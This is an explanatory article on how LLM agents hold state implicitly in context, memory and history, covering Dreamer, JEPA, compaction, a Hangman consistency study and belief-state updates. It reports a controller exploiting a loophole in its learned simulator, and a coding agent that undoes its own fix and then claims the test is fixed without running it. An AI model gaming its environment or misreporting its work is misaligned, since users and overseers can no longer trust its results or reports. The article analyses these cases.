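# Implicit World Models in LLM Agents: How State Is Held in Prompts, Memory and Interaction History

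## What is a world model, and when is one implicit?

A world model is whatever an agent uses to represent the state of its environment and predict how actions will change that state. Psychologists and control engineers have worked with versions of the idea for decades. In machine learning, the term has usually meant a neural network built and trained for this purpose, so that an agent can try out actions in the model as well as in the world.

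Agents built on large language models (LLMs) do not fit this description well. An LLM is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To turn an LLM into an agent, a developer connects it to tools such as a browser or a command line and, at each step, gives it the instructions and some or all of what has happened so far, as text. Usually no part of the system is designed to store the state of the environment. Yet these agents complete long tasks, which suggests that something in them keeps track of at least some of that state.

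Whether LLM agents have a world model depends partly on what counts as one, and the term is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a bare rule for choosing actions can implicitly contain a model of the world.

### The basic terms

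For a household robot making tea, the *state* is the set of facts about the kitchen at a given moment that determine what can happen next: the milk is in the fridge, the fridge door is shut, the kettle is empty. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the robot at one step, here through a camera image. It usually leaves out much of the state. When the fridge door is shut, for example, the image doesn't show the milk. An *action* is something the robot does, such as opening the door. The *interaction history* is the sequence of all observations and actions so far in the task. If the robot put the milk in the fridge a few minutes ago, its history includes that event even though the current image doesn't show the milk.

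The *transition function* is the rule that gives the next state, or its probabilities, from the present state and an action. Opening the shut door leads to a kitchen with an open door and the milk where it was. Probabilities come in because the robot is rarely the only thing moving: somebody else may finish the milk in the meantime. In Zhu's notation, simplified to a single environment:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

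The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, while the observation $o_t$ depends only on $s_t$. The history up to time $t$ is the list $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$.

The robot never receives $s_t$, so it has to infer its representation of the kitchen from the history. Zhu warns against confusing this representation with the true state, because a learned representation need not match the state item by item. In theory the ideal representation is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states given the history, but in practice a cruder one is enough if it preserves what the agent needs to choose well.

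### Carrying a state forward

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent whose parts are unusually easy to tell apart. It plays a racing game, viewed from above, on randomly generated tracks, and earns points for covering as much of the track as possible in the least time. It has an encoder, a recurrent network (one that passes a set of numbers from each step to the next) and a controller. One step of play goes like this:

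1. The encoder compresses the current frame of the game into $z$, a list of 32 numbers.
2. The controller multiplies $z$ and the recurrent network's hidden state $h$ by a table of weights and adds a constant. The result is the action: how much to steer, accelerate and brake.
3. The game carries out the action and returns the next frame.
4. The recurrent network takes $z$, the action and the old $h$, and computes a new $h$ for the next step.

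The recurrent network also predicts the next $z$ as a probability distribution, since the same action in the same situation can lead to different outcomes.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. They recorded 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random, trained the encoder to compress the frames so that a decoder could rebuild them, and then trained the recurrent network to predict each $z$ from what came before. Only the controller had access to the score. It has 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million for the encoder and its decoder and 420,000 for the recurrent network, so nearly everything the agent has learned about the game is in the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber present their design as a simplified form of ideas from a series of papers, beginning in 1990, in which Schmidhuber combined recurrent world models with controllers.

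The agent drove worse without $h$. With $z$ alone, it averaged 632 ± 251 points over 100 trials, wobbling and missing the sharper corners. With both $z$ and $h$, it averaged 906 ± 21, just above the 900 needed to solve the game.

The gap of 274 points probably overstates what a carried state adds, because removing $h$ also shrinks the controller from 867 parameters to 99. When Ha and Schmidhuber gave the $z$-only controller an extra layer, its average rose to 788 ± 141, so a more flexible controller recovers over half the gap without memory. The remaining 118 points, and the much steadier driving, do seem to come from $h$. But $h$ summarises the past and also contains information about what is coming, because training shaped it for predicting the next frame, so the comparison cannot separate the value of remembering from the value of predicting.

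### Practising inside the model

During a race the agent never runs its model forward to compare possible futures. It could, because a network that predicts the next $z$ can take its own prediction as input and keep predicting without the game.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the same work, tested this on a scenario from the shooting game *Doom* where the player must dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the recurrent network to predict both the next $z$ and whether the player dies at the next step. That made it a complete substitute for the game, and they trained the controller entirely inside it. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

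The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random (210). In early experiments, the controller had exploited a loophole in the model by moving in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game. At 1.15, where the model was noisier and harder to exploit, the controller averaged 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. A model that can be run separately from its environment may therefore still be badly wrong about that environment, but researchers can detect the error by comparing the two scores.

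The encoder has a weakness of its own. As Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out, it computes $z$ from the current frame alone, so nothing the agent has seen before can help it interpret what is in front of it. Dreamer, an agent by Danijar Hafner and co-workers, removes that restriction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, which has these three pieces at its core, with $x_t$ for the sensory input:

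$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Suppose Dreamer ran the tea robot. While the fridge is shut, $h$ can carry the fact that there is milk inside. When the robot opens the door, the model first uses $h$ alone to predict $\hat{z}$, which represents a shelf with milk on it. The encoder then computes $z$ from $h$ and the actual image. If someone has taken the milk, $z$ and $\hat{z}$ differ. The next $h$ is computed from $z$, so the model's state now represents the milk as missing. Training uses the difference mainly to bring predictions closer to the encoder's output and, more weakly, to make that output easier to predict.

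Dreamer learns its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, from what Hafner and colleagues call imagined trajectories. Each trajectory starts from a moment of recorded experience and continues without sensory input. At each step, one network (the actor) picks an action, the model updates $h$ and uses $\hat{z}$ in place of $z$, and other predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues. The trajectory runs for 16 steps, and another network (the critic) estimates the reward beyond them. Dreamer uses these trajectories only in training. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action from the current $h$ and $z$ without looking ahead.

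Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration, and that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data or a hand-made curriculum. They also ran the model by itself, and it predicted the next 45 frames of a maze from five images and the full list of actions. *Nature* published the work in 2025, and a successor, Dreamer 4, followed the same year.

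### Memory and prediction as separate modules

In both of these agents, the hidden state of one recurrent network serves as memory and as the basis for prediction. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed separating the two functions. The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) presents his proposal, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had outlined four months earlier.

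The outline has six modules. Perception estimates the current state from sensor signals. The world model fills in what perception misses (the milk behind the door) and predicts plausible future states. A separate short-term memory stores the current and predicted states and their costs. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the cost module rates the predicted results with a single number, the cost, which measures the agent's discomfort, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task. To act, the system searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, carries out its first action and then searches again. Unlike Dreamer, it makes these predictions while choosing an action. In slides for a talk that April, LeCun (2022) also sketched a faster mode, in which the system reacts directly to the perceived state and running the world model is optional.

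LeCun proposes a world model that predicts an abstract representation of the next input from an abstract representation of the current one, rather than predicting images. The model can then leave out irrelevant detail, much as a driver has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but can ignore the leaves on the trees. LeCun calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Zhu gives the extreme case of how it can fail, an encoder that turns every history into the same constant and so makes prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, the training recipe in Meta's outline also rewards representations for being informative about their inputs. Dreamer gets similar protection from having to rebuild its inputs.

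All this was a plan. The part that matters most for tracking a situation is using the short-term memory to keep track of the world state, and Meta AI listed how to do that as an open question.

LeCun, who now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing world models along JEPA lines, remains critical of LLMs. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence as "complete BS". *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that LLMs lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. As evidence, he cited robots that still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he said that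 any system acting in the real or the digital world, not only a robot, needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions".

That seems right as a requirement for acting safely, but it doesn't specify which part of the system must have the ability. LeCun also told the Seoul audience that LLMs excel at coding. An agent that edits and runs code does better if it can anticipate what its commands will do, so its success is some evidence that a system with no world-model module can have the ability LeCun asks for. The evidence is weak because the agent can also succeed by trying a command and reading the output. Zhu notes that researchers have also begun to explore using general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots.

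### Explicit and implicit

In the designs above, a world model holds the current state and predicts the next one. Something can do either without the other. For example, a note on the fridge door that reads "milk inside" records part of a kitchen's state but doesn't predict how it will change. A physics textbook can help someone who already knows the state predict the next one, but it contains no information about that kitchen.

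A world model is *explicit* when it is a separate component, with a defined state and an update rule, that people can inspect and run on its own. It is *implicit* when no such component exists and the agent relies instead on four things it already has: the context (the text the language model receives at one step), external memory (notes or records stored outside the context and retrieved when needed), the language model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

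| System | What holds the current state | What predicts the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent | $z$ and the hidden state $h$ | the recurrent network |
| Dreamer, by Hafner and colleagues | $h$ and $z$, with $h$ helping to determine $z$ | the same recurrent model, through $\hat{z}$ |
| LeCun's proposal | the short-term memory module | the world-model module |
| A typical LLM agent | context, external memory and activations | the LLM that also chooses the actions |

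A world model can be explicit even when people can't read its state directly. Dreamer's $h$ is a list of numbers, but engineers know where it is, can decode it into a picture and can run it forward. Some systems are only partly explicit. An LLM agent that keeps a table of where everything is, with a fixed rule for updating it, holds its state explicitly but leaves prediction to the LLM. Other agents predict explicitly, using a separate model trained to simulate what a web page will do after a click, but their state stays scattered through the history.

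Zhu shows how next-token prediction can train one network both to choose actions and to predict their results. A task can be written as a single text containing the goal, the first observation, the first action, the second observation, and so on. A network that learns to continue such texts has to predict an action wherever an action comes next, which makes it a policy. Wherever an observation comes next, it has to predict what the environment will return after that action, which makes it a transition function over observations. Training treats both kinds of prediction alike, and the network does not need a separate part for each. The argument shows that an LLM can learn a world model this way, but not that a given LLM has learned a good one. Zhu adds that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches.

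Definitions of "explicit" and "implicit" vary. Oh classifies models by prediction alone. An explicit model has a transition function that can be queried directly, while an implicit model's knowledge of the world is embedded in learned representations. Zhu uses "explicit" for a training method in which a network is trained on recorded interactions to predict the results of actions, even if the trained network is not divided into separate components. By the definition above, that network's world model is still implicit.

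Oh and some others use "implicit" only for what a network has learned. This suits questions about general knowledge but leaves out much of what an agent depends on in a particular task. An LLM's weights may well contain the fact that people keep milk in fridges and that it stays there when the door shuts. But if a robot put a carton of milk away five minutes ago, that fact has to reach the network through the context, either directly or by way of a stored note, because training ended long before.

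## Where does an LLM agent keep its picture of the world?

The program that runs around the model, often called a harness, has to get that fact to the network. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions, a few facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The loop stops when the model replies with a message for the user.

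Codex keeps these requests stateless by including the whole conversation in each one, so OpenAI's server doesn't have to store it between requests. The harness also avoids changing anything it has already sent. When the current folder changes during a task, Codex leaves the old statement about the folder in place and adds a new one at the end. The prompt then has two statements, one of them out of date, and the model has to infer from their order which one holds. So the context is a log of events, and the model has to work out the present state from it.

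### The context as state

Write $g$ for the instructions and the user's request. In the notation used earlier, the context at step $t$, and the rule for extending it, are:

$$c_t = (g, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot (a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The dot means "followed by". The model supplies the action $a_t$ and the environment supplies the observation $o_{t+1}$. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* that LLM agents in effect use this context as their state. They call it a natural default, since nothing is deliberately discarded, but at every step the model has to recover the useful facts from a longer text.

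Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, makes the idea formal. He argues that an LLM is already a world model, though a very restricted one. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, the set of all tokens, and $V^*$ the set of all finite sequences of tokens. Then the states, the actions and the transition function are:

$$S = V^*, \qquad A = V, \qquad T(s, a) = s \cdot a$$

The state is the text so far, the only action is to choose the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. This transition function is trivial, so everything the LLM has learned goes into choosing the token. Dubois also notes that a general world model can keep its state as a stored variable, while an LLM derives it again from the context on each pass.

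The formalism fits a model writing by itself better than it fits an agent, because some of the tokens in an agent's context come from outside. When a coding agent runs a test, for example, the output depends on the files on the disk, and no rule about appending text determines it. Appending is the transition function of the transcript, but the files have a separate one, which the computer carries out, and the agent sees only some of the results.

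### Weights, context, activations and external memory

The four places that can hold an agent's implicit world model differ mainly in when they change.

The weights, and the general knowledge in them, stay fixed throughout the task. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, calls LLMs static because typically the only thing that changes while an agent runs is the text it receives, whether from its own messages, retrieval or tools.

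The context usually grows with every step. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's larger models.

External memory changes whenever the agent or the harness saves something, but the change doesn't affect the model until something loads it into the context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, counts lists of open commitments, permissions and login credentials as external memory, along with notes. An expired permission that is still stored can let an agent do something it is no longer allowed to do.

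The network must compute activations for any text added to the context. Recomputing them for the whole prompt at every step would take a lot of processing, so providers cache them. According to Bolin, OpenAI's system can reuse earlier computation only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so Codex avoids editing what it has already sent. The model's reply depends on the same text with or without caching.

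An agent can also leave information in the environment and look it up later. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, recommends keeping file paths, links and stored queries in the context and loading the data they point to only when the agent needs it. The agent then reads a file's current contents instead of relying on a copy in the context that may be out of date.

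### How a coding agent can lose its own edit

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) gives a made-up but realistic example of a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The table follows this example and adds where each new piece of information is stored.

| Step | What the agent does | What is new, and where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | The failure message is in the context. The knowledge of how to read it is in the weights. |
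| 2 | Opens the relevant files | A copy of the code is in the context, including an expiry check that uses `<`. |
| 3 | Guesses that the check should use `<=` | The guess is in the context if the model writes it out. Otherwise it exists only in the activations. |
| 4 | Edits the file | The corrected code is on the disk. The edit command is in the context. |
| 5 | Runs the tests again and gets a different failure | The new failure message is in the context. |
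| 6 | Edits the file again and brings back `<` | The old bug is on the disk again. Both edit commands are in the context. |

The agent then reports that it has fixed the test, without running it. Upreti and colleagues say the agent overwrote the edit because it had no model of what it did before. They don't explain how this happens, but the table suggests one way. After step 4, the context contains a complete copy of the old code and a command that changed one character of it. The current version of the file appears nowhere in the context, so the model has to work it out by combining the two. If it rewrites the whole function by copying from the old code, it brings back the `<`.

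A long context can cause the same mistake. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows (known as context rot), so the edit command may still be in the context but have too little influence. Or the harness may have removed the command to save space. Reopening the file before the second edit would help in all of these cases because the agent would see the current code, including the `<=`. It would not see the reason for the `<=`, though, and could still "correct" it back.

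### What agent designs do with a growing log

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023, is a simple example of an agent that keeps its picture of the world in its context. As Chittepu and colleagues describe it, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and both are appended to the context. Many later agents do the same, even when they add planning or reflection on failed attempts. This works until the context is full or so long that the model uses it badly.

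Two other designs from 2023 keep most of the record outside the context. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, stores a simulated character's experiences in a "memory stream" and retrieves entries according to how recent and relevant they are. MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, moves text between the context and external storage, an idea borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small main memory and its large disk. In both designs, the quality of the agent's picture of the world at any step depends on whether the right entries were loaded into the context.

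Current products mostly use simpler methods. An agent can keep notes in a plain file, such as a to-do list or a NOTES.md file, and read them later. In Anthropic's example, Claude played *Pokémon* and kept maps of the areas it had explored and running tallies over thousands of steps, such as how many levels its Pikachu had gained towards a target of ten. Nobody had told it how to organise these notes. After its context was reset, it read them and carried on playing.

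The other common method is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. In the version that Anthropic's service runs automatically, it goes like this:

1. The service notices that the prompt has passed a set length.
2. It has the model summarise the conversation. In one 2026 version of the default instructions, Anthropic tells the model to include "the state, next steps, learnings etc."
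3. It drops everything before the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary as if it were the start of the conversation.

Step 2 is one of the few points in an ordinary agent's run where the model is explicitly asked to describe the state. It answers in free text and decides what to include. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops repetitive tool output. As of late 2025, the harness also added the five files the agent had used most recently. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that keeps the last few turns word for word and summarises only the earlier ones.

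When a summary is written, nobody knows which details will matter later, so it may leave out something important. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context". Ding and colleagues make a similar point about memory in general, that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier a later action needs and still do well on tests of overall recall. For the coding agent, writing "changed the expiry check from `<` to `<=`" instead of "looked into the expiry code" would be enough to protect the edit.

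A milder method deletes only old tool results. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the service clears the oldest results first and replaces each with a placeholder. By default, it keeps the tool requests. This might help in the coding example, since it would remove the outdated copy of the code and keep the command that changed it.

Codex's compaction is harder to inspect. Early versions produced an ordinary summary, but Bolin reports that the newer version returns a list of items, including an encrypted one that "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The agent's picture of the task passes through that item, which the user can't read.

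Developers also have to decide whether to keep a model's reasoning, the text that many current models write before they answer or act. If the reasoning contains a conclusion that appears nowhere else, deleting it removes part of the agent's picture of the world. Anthropic's service dropped the reasoning from earlier turns for older Opus and Sonnet models, but keeps it by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the full reasoning is sent back and forth in encrypted form, and that the server decrypts it when it builds the next prompt.

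Keeping the reasoning limits how a harness can edit the rest of the log. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service returns an error if a developer has altered the messages before a piece of reasoning. This is meant to stop others from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. A harness that rewrites its history must now use methods Anthropic supports or let the service drop the affected reasoning.

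### Seven parts of a scattered model

All these methods choose which text the model gets, but none sorts that text by the kind of knowledge it contains. Upreti and colleagues try to do this by listing seven components that an agent's world model needs. For each, they describe its usual condition in today's LLM agents and an explicit form that developers could give it.

| Component | What it covers | Condition in current LLM agents | Possible explicit form |
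|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the world | In the weights, partly unreliable | Knowledge graph |
| Tool or action model | When each tool works, what it does, how reliable it is | Descriptions in ordinary language | Specification in a formal planning language |
| Environment dynamics | How the environment responds to actions | Based on what tools return | State machine or learned model |
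| Self-model | The agent's abilities, limits and uncertainty | Fragmentary, with confidence judged one step at a time | Register of capabilities |
| Other-agent model | Users, other agents, adversaries | Implicit and partial | Explicit models of each |
| Task model | What the user wants, as opposed to the literal request | Rebuilt at every call | A maintained statement of the goal |
| Causal model | Cause and effect, including what would have happened otherwise | Largely absent | Causal graph |

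This analysis includes no experiment. Its entries on current agents are judgements based on other people's work, and describing causal knowledge as "largely absent" seems too strong for agents that routinely find the cause of a bug. Upreti and colleagues acknowledge that the components overlap, since knowing what a tool does is a special case of knowing what causes what. They predict that agents with explicit, maintainable world models will score better on measures such as consistency over time, even when they complete the same number of tasks as agents without such models. They leave the benchmark that could test this to future work.

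The list also has no row for the present state of the environment. It covers how files and tools behave, but the fact that line 40 now reads `<=` doesn't clearly belong to any of the seven. Upreti and colleagues do say an agent should write what it has learned back into its world model after each step. Most LLM agents come closest to this by adding another entry to the log.

### The Hangman test

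So far, every fact about the current task has been written down somewhere, if only in the agent's reasoning. Hangman is a good test of whether a model can also hold a fact about the task that is written nowhere, because the host has to choose a word, keep it secret and answer questions about it.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three commercial chatbots in November 2025. Each replied that it had a word in mind, and answered when asked whether the word contained an A. Google's Gemini 3 also displayed a summary of its reasoning, which gave the word as GALAXY on the first turn and JUNGLE on the second, when it answered that there was no A.

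Hangman is one of what Baldelli and colleagues call private state interactive tasks. The assistant privately chooses a secret $s$ from a set $D$. At each round the user sends a message $x_t$, and the assistant must give the reply that a fixed rule $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ determines, where $H_{t-1}$ is the public conversation so far. In Hangman the rule is simply to say truthfully where the guessed letter occurs. A public-only agent is one whose reply depends on nothing except the conversation:

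$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Baldelli and colleagues argue that such an agent can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret open and that all its replies fit one fixed secret. Suppose the conversation so far fits both GALAXY and JUNGLE, and the user asks whether the secret contains the letter A. The agent must say yes if the secret is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE. But the secret doesn't appear in $\pi$, so the probability of each reply is the same in both cases, and the agent can't be certain to answer correctly in both. If it answers at random, it may still contradict the secret.

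The argument is sound if either word could have been the secret, but the theorem as stated is too strong. The paper defines replies as consistent if *some* fixed secret fits them all. An agent built to play "planet" in every game would satisfy this, keep the word out of the conversation and need no memory, because its weights would contain the word. So would an agent that worked out a word from the user's opening message by a fixed rule and repeated the calculation each turn. But a public-only agent can't make a free choice, leave it unrecorded and stick to it.

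Baldelli and colleagues then tested four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Besides Hangman, they used a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and answers a student's questions about symptoms. After four turns they split the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word or condition. They used five candidates, including the revealed secret, and all five fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it said yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the rest. It failed automatically if it had already given the secret away.

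Each model played 50 games per task under each arrangement. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

| What the model had besides the conversation | Hangman | Medical exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Entries from one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
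| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |

Without any memory, the models failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually rejected every candidate, including the word it had revealed in the other branch. The larger one tended to accept several words in Hangman. It also strongly favoured the word "planet", but this evidently wasn't enough to keep it consistent, since it passed only 12% of its Hangman games. Splitting the conversation after two, six or eight turns made little difference.

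The existing memory systems did badly in Hangman because they store only what appears in the conversation. One of them, Mem0, had recorded that the user had six lives and wanted to guess the letter H, but not the secret word, which had never been mentioned. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that these systems do no better than a model without memory. That is true of Hangman, but in the medical exercise Mem0 raised the larger GPT-OSS model's pass rate from 26% to 50%, and the researchers don't explain why.

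Their own remedy is a short block of text, hidden from the user, with sections for goals, facts and current notes. The harness puts it into the prompt at every turn. In one game it contained the secret word, the letters guessed so far, the pattern and the number of lives left. The notes worked much better when a fixed step made the model update them every turn than when updating was left to the model. They usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the earlier reasoning.

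Notes weren't always enough. The smaller Qwen3 model passed at most 20% of the medical games under any arrangement, and without memory it often told the student the diagnosis. Still, the large gains elsewhere came from writing the secret down. The memory is private only in that the user can't see it, and the model reads it as more text in its context.

### Why cached activations don't store the secret

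The cache of activations from earlier turns doesn't give a standard LLM a separate place to store an unwritten choice. Apart from small rounding differences, the activations at any point depend only on the weights and the text up to that point. If the text is the same whether the secret word is GALAXY or JUNGLE, the activations are the same too. Randomness enters only when the system picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text.

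The activations may well favour one word before the model has written any. The text and the weights determine that preference, so the model could recompute it on the next turn without having stored it. Dreamer, the agent described earlier, instead draws part of its state, $z$, at random and passes it to the next step, so its state can contain the result of a random choice that appears in none of its observations.

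Gemini's GALAXY was slightly different because the model did write the word in its reasoning. While that text was in the context, the activations for everything after it, including the six blanks on the board, could have contained information about the word. Removing the reasoning would normally remove that information too. With a cache like the one Bolin describes, the prompt no longer matches the cached version from the deletion onwards, so the system has to recompute the activations for the blanks without GALAXY in the context.

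If the service keeps the model's reasoning, the secret word stays available. The setup in the last row of the results table is close to the default for newer Claude models, so an agent built on one of them may now be able to host a fair game without a notes file. The model would still need to have written the word in its reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, these models can skip reasoning when a request looks simple, and a request to play Hangman may well look simple to them.

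## Is the interaction history enough in principle?

In Hangman, the models lost the secret word because they had made it up and never written it down. Most of the facts an agent needs, however, are about the environment, such as which code is on the disk, and the agent's observations provide evidence about them. For these facts, the complete interaction history is always enough, in the sense that no agent with the same observations could choose better actions by using anything else. The network still has to work out the present state from the history, and some histories probably require more computation than a single pass through the network allows.

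### Why nothing beyond the history can help

An environment is *partially observable* when an observation can leave out part of the state, as in the tea robot's kitchen. The standard formal description of such an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the transition function, the probability of each observation in each state, a reward, and the probabilities of the starting states. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that in a fully observable environment the current state is sufficient for both prediction and control, so the agent could ignore the past.

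When an agent's current observation is incomplete, earlier observations and actions can help it choose what to do next. The complete history contains all the information the agent has received, so a rule that assigns an action to every possible history can do as well as any agent could. Even the best available action may fail, however, because the history can lack relevant information. If nobody has looked in a cupboard, for example, the history may contain almost no information about what is inside.

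The guarantee no longer holds once a harness has compacted the history. It also assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. A record of opened cupboards is little use to a robot that doesn't know how often it overlooks things. An LLM agent has to get most of this knowledge from its weights. If some of it is missing, the agent can treat the unknown rule as one more hidden fact and infer it from experience. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to model an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in.

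### Replacing the history with a belief state

A belief state is a compact replacement for the growing history. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability that the state is $s$, given the history up to time $t$. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, the agent updates the belief in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, call prediction and correction:

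$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{p(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)\, \bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(o_{t+1} \mid s'', a_t)\, \bar b_{t+1}(s'')}$$

The first line moves the probabilities forward according to the transition function. The second multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the actual observation in that state, then divides by the total so the probabilities add up to one. The observation depends on the action here because what a robot sees depends on which door it opens.

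Suppose a mug is in one of three cupboards, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The robot opens the first and sees no mug, but it has a 10% chance of overlooking a mug that is there. Nothing moves, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Cupboard | Probability before | Chance of seeing no mug | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
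| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.55, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the robot then opens the second cupboard and again sees nothing, the probabilities become about 0.18, 0.11 and 0.71. The first cupboard is again more likely than the second to hold the mug, because the robot has searched both equally well and the first was more likely at the start.

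The prediction step matters when things can move. Suppose that if the mug is in the second cupboard after the first look, there is a 20% chance that somebody moves it to the first. The probabilities then shift to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 before the robot has seen anything new. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong answers whenever the state can change.

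A belief can replace the history because it contains everything in the history that affects the probability of future observations under any plan. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same best plan. The agent can also update the belief using only the old belief, its last action and the new observation.

A belief is not always compact, however. Three numbers are enough to describe a belief over three cupboards, but twenty objects that could each be in any of ten places have $10^{20}$ possible arrangements, too many to list. Choosing the best action from a belief is also hard. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite results that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory) when the number of steps is limited, and undecidable when it is not. Practical systems therefore have to approximate.

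### Having the information and extracting it

An interaction history determines a belief, given the starting probabilities and the rules of the environment. That belief still has to be computed, just as a reader given the number 8,051 still has to work out that its prime factors are 83 and 97. Whether an agent can act on the belief therefore depends on what its network actually computes.

Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that LLM agents are badly placed to work out beliefs from their interaction history. They write that longer contexts and written reasoning "accumulate text. They do not accumulate probability mass." The LLM receives the history as a particular text, so it may react to differences that should not matter. If the robot looks in the second cupboard before the first, it should end up with exactly the same belief as it would in the original order, but the log is different and the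 LLM may choose a different action. The usual design doesn't guarantee that this won't happen. But a good enough network could arrive at the same belief from both logs, so the argument doesn't show that LLMs compute beliefs badly. Chattopadhayay and Halder propose a separate module that updates the belief and gives the LLM only the result.

### What a single pass can compute

An LLM produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in the context in parallel. A longer history therefore adds more parallel computation to each pass, but no more sequential steps.

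Computer scientists describe this limit with two classes of problems, which *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines. $TC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which turn on when enough of their inputs are on. $NC^1$ contains the problems solvable by circuits that use two-input gates and have depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Everything in $TC^0$ is also in $NC^1$. In a single pass, a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all LLMs, can solve only problems in $TC^0$ if its depth is fixed and its numerical precision grows no faster than logarithmically with the input's length.

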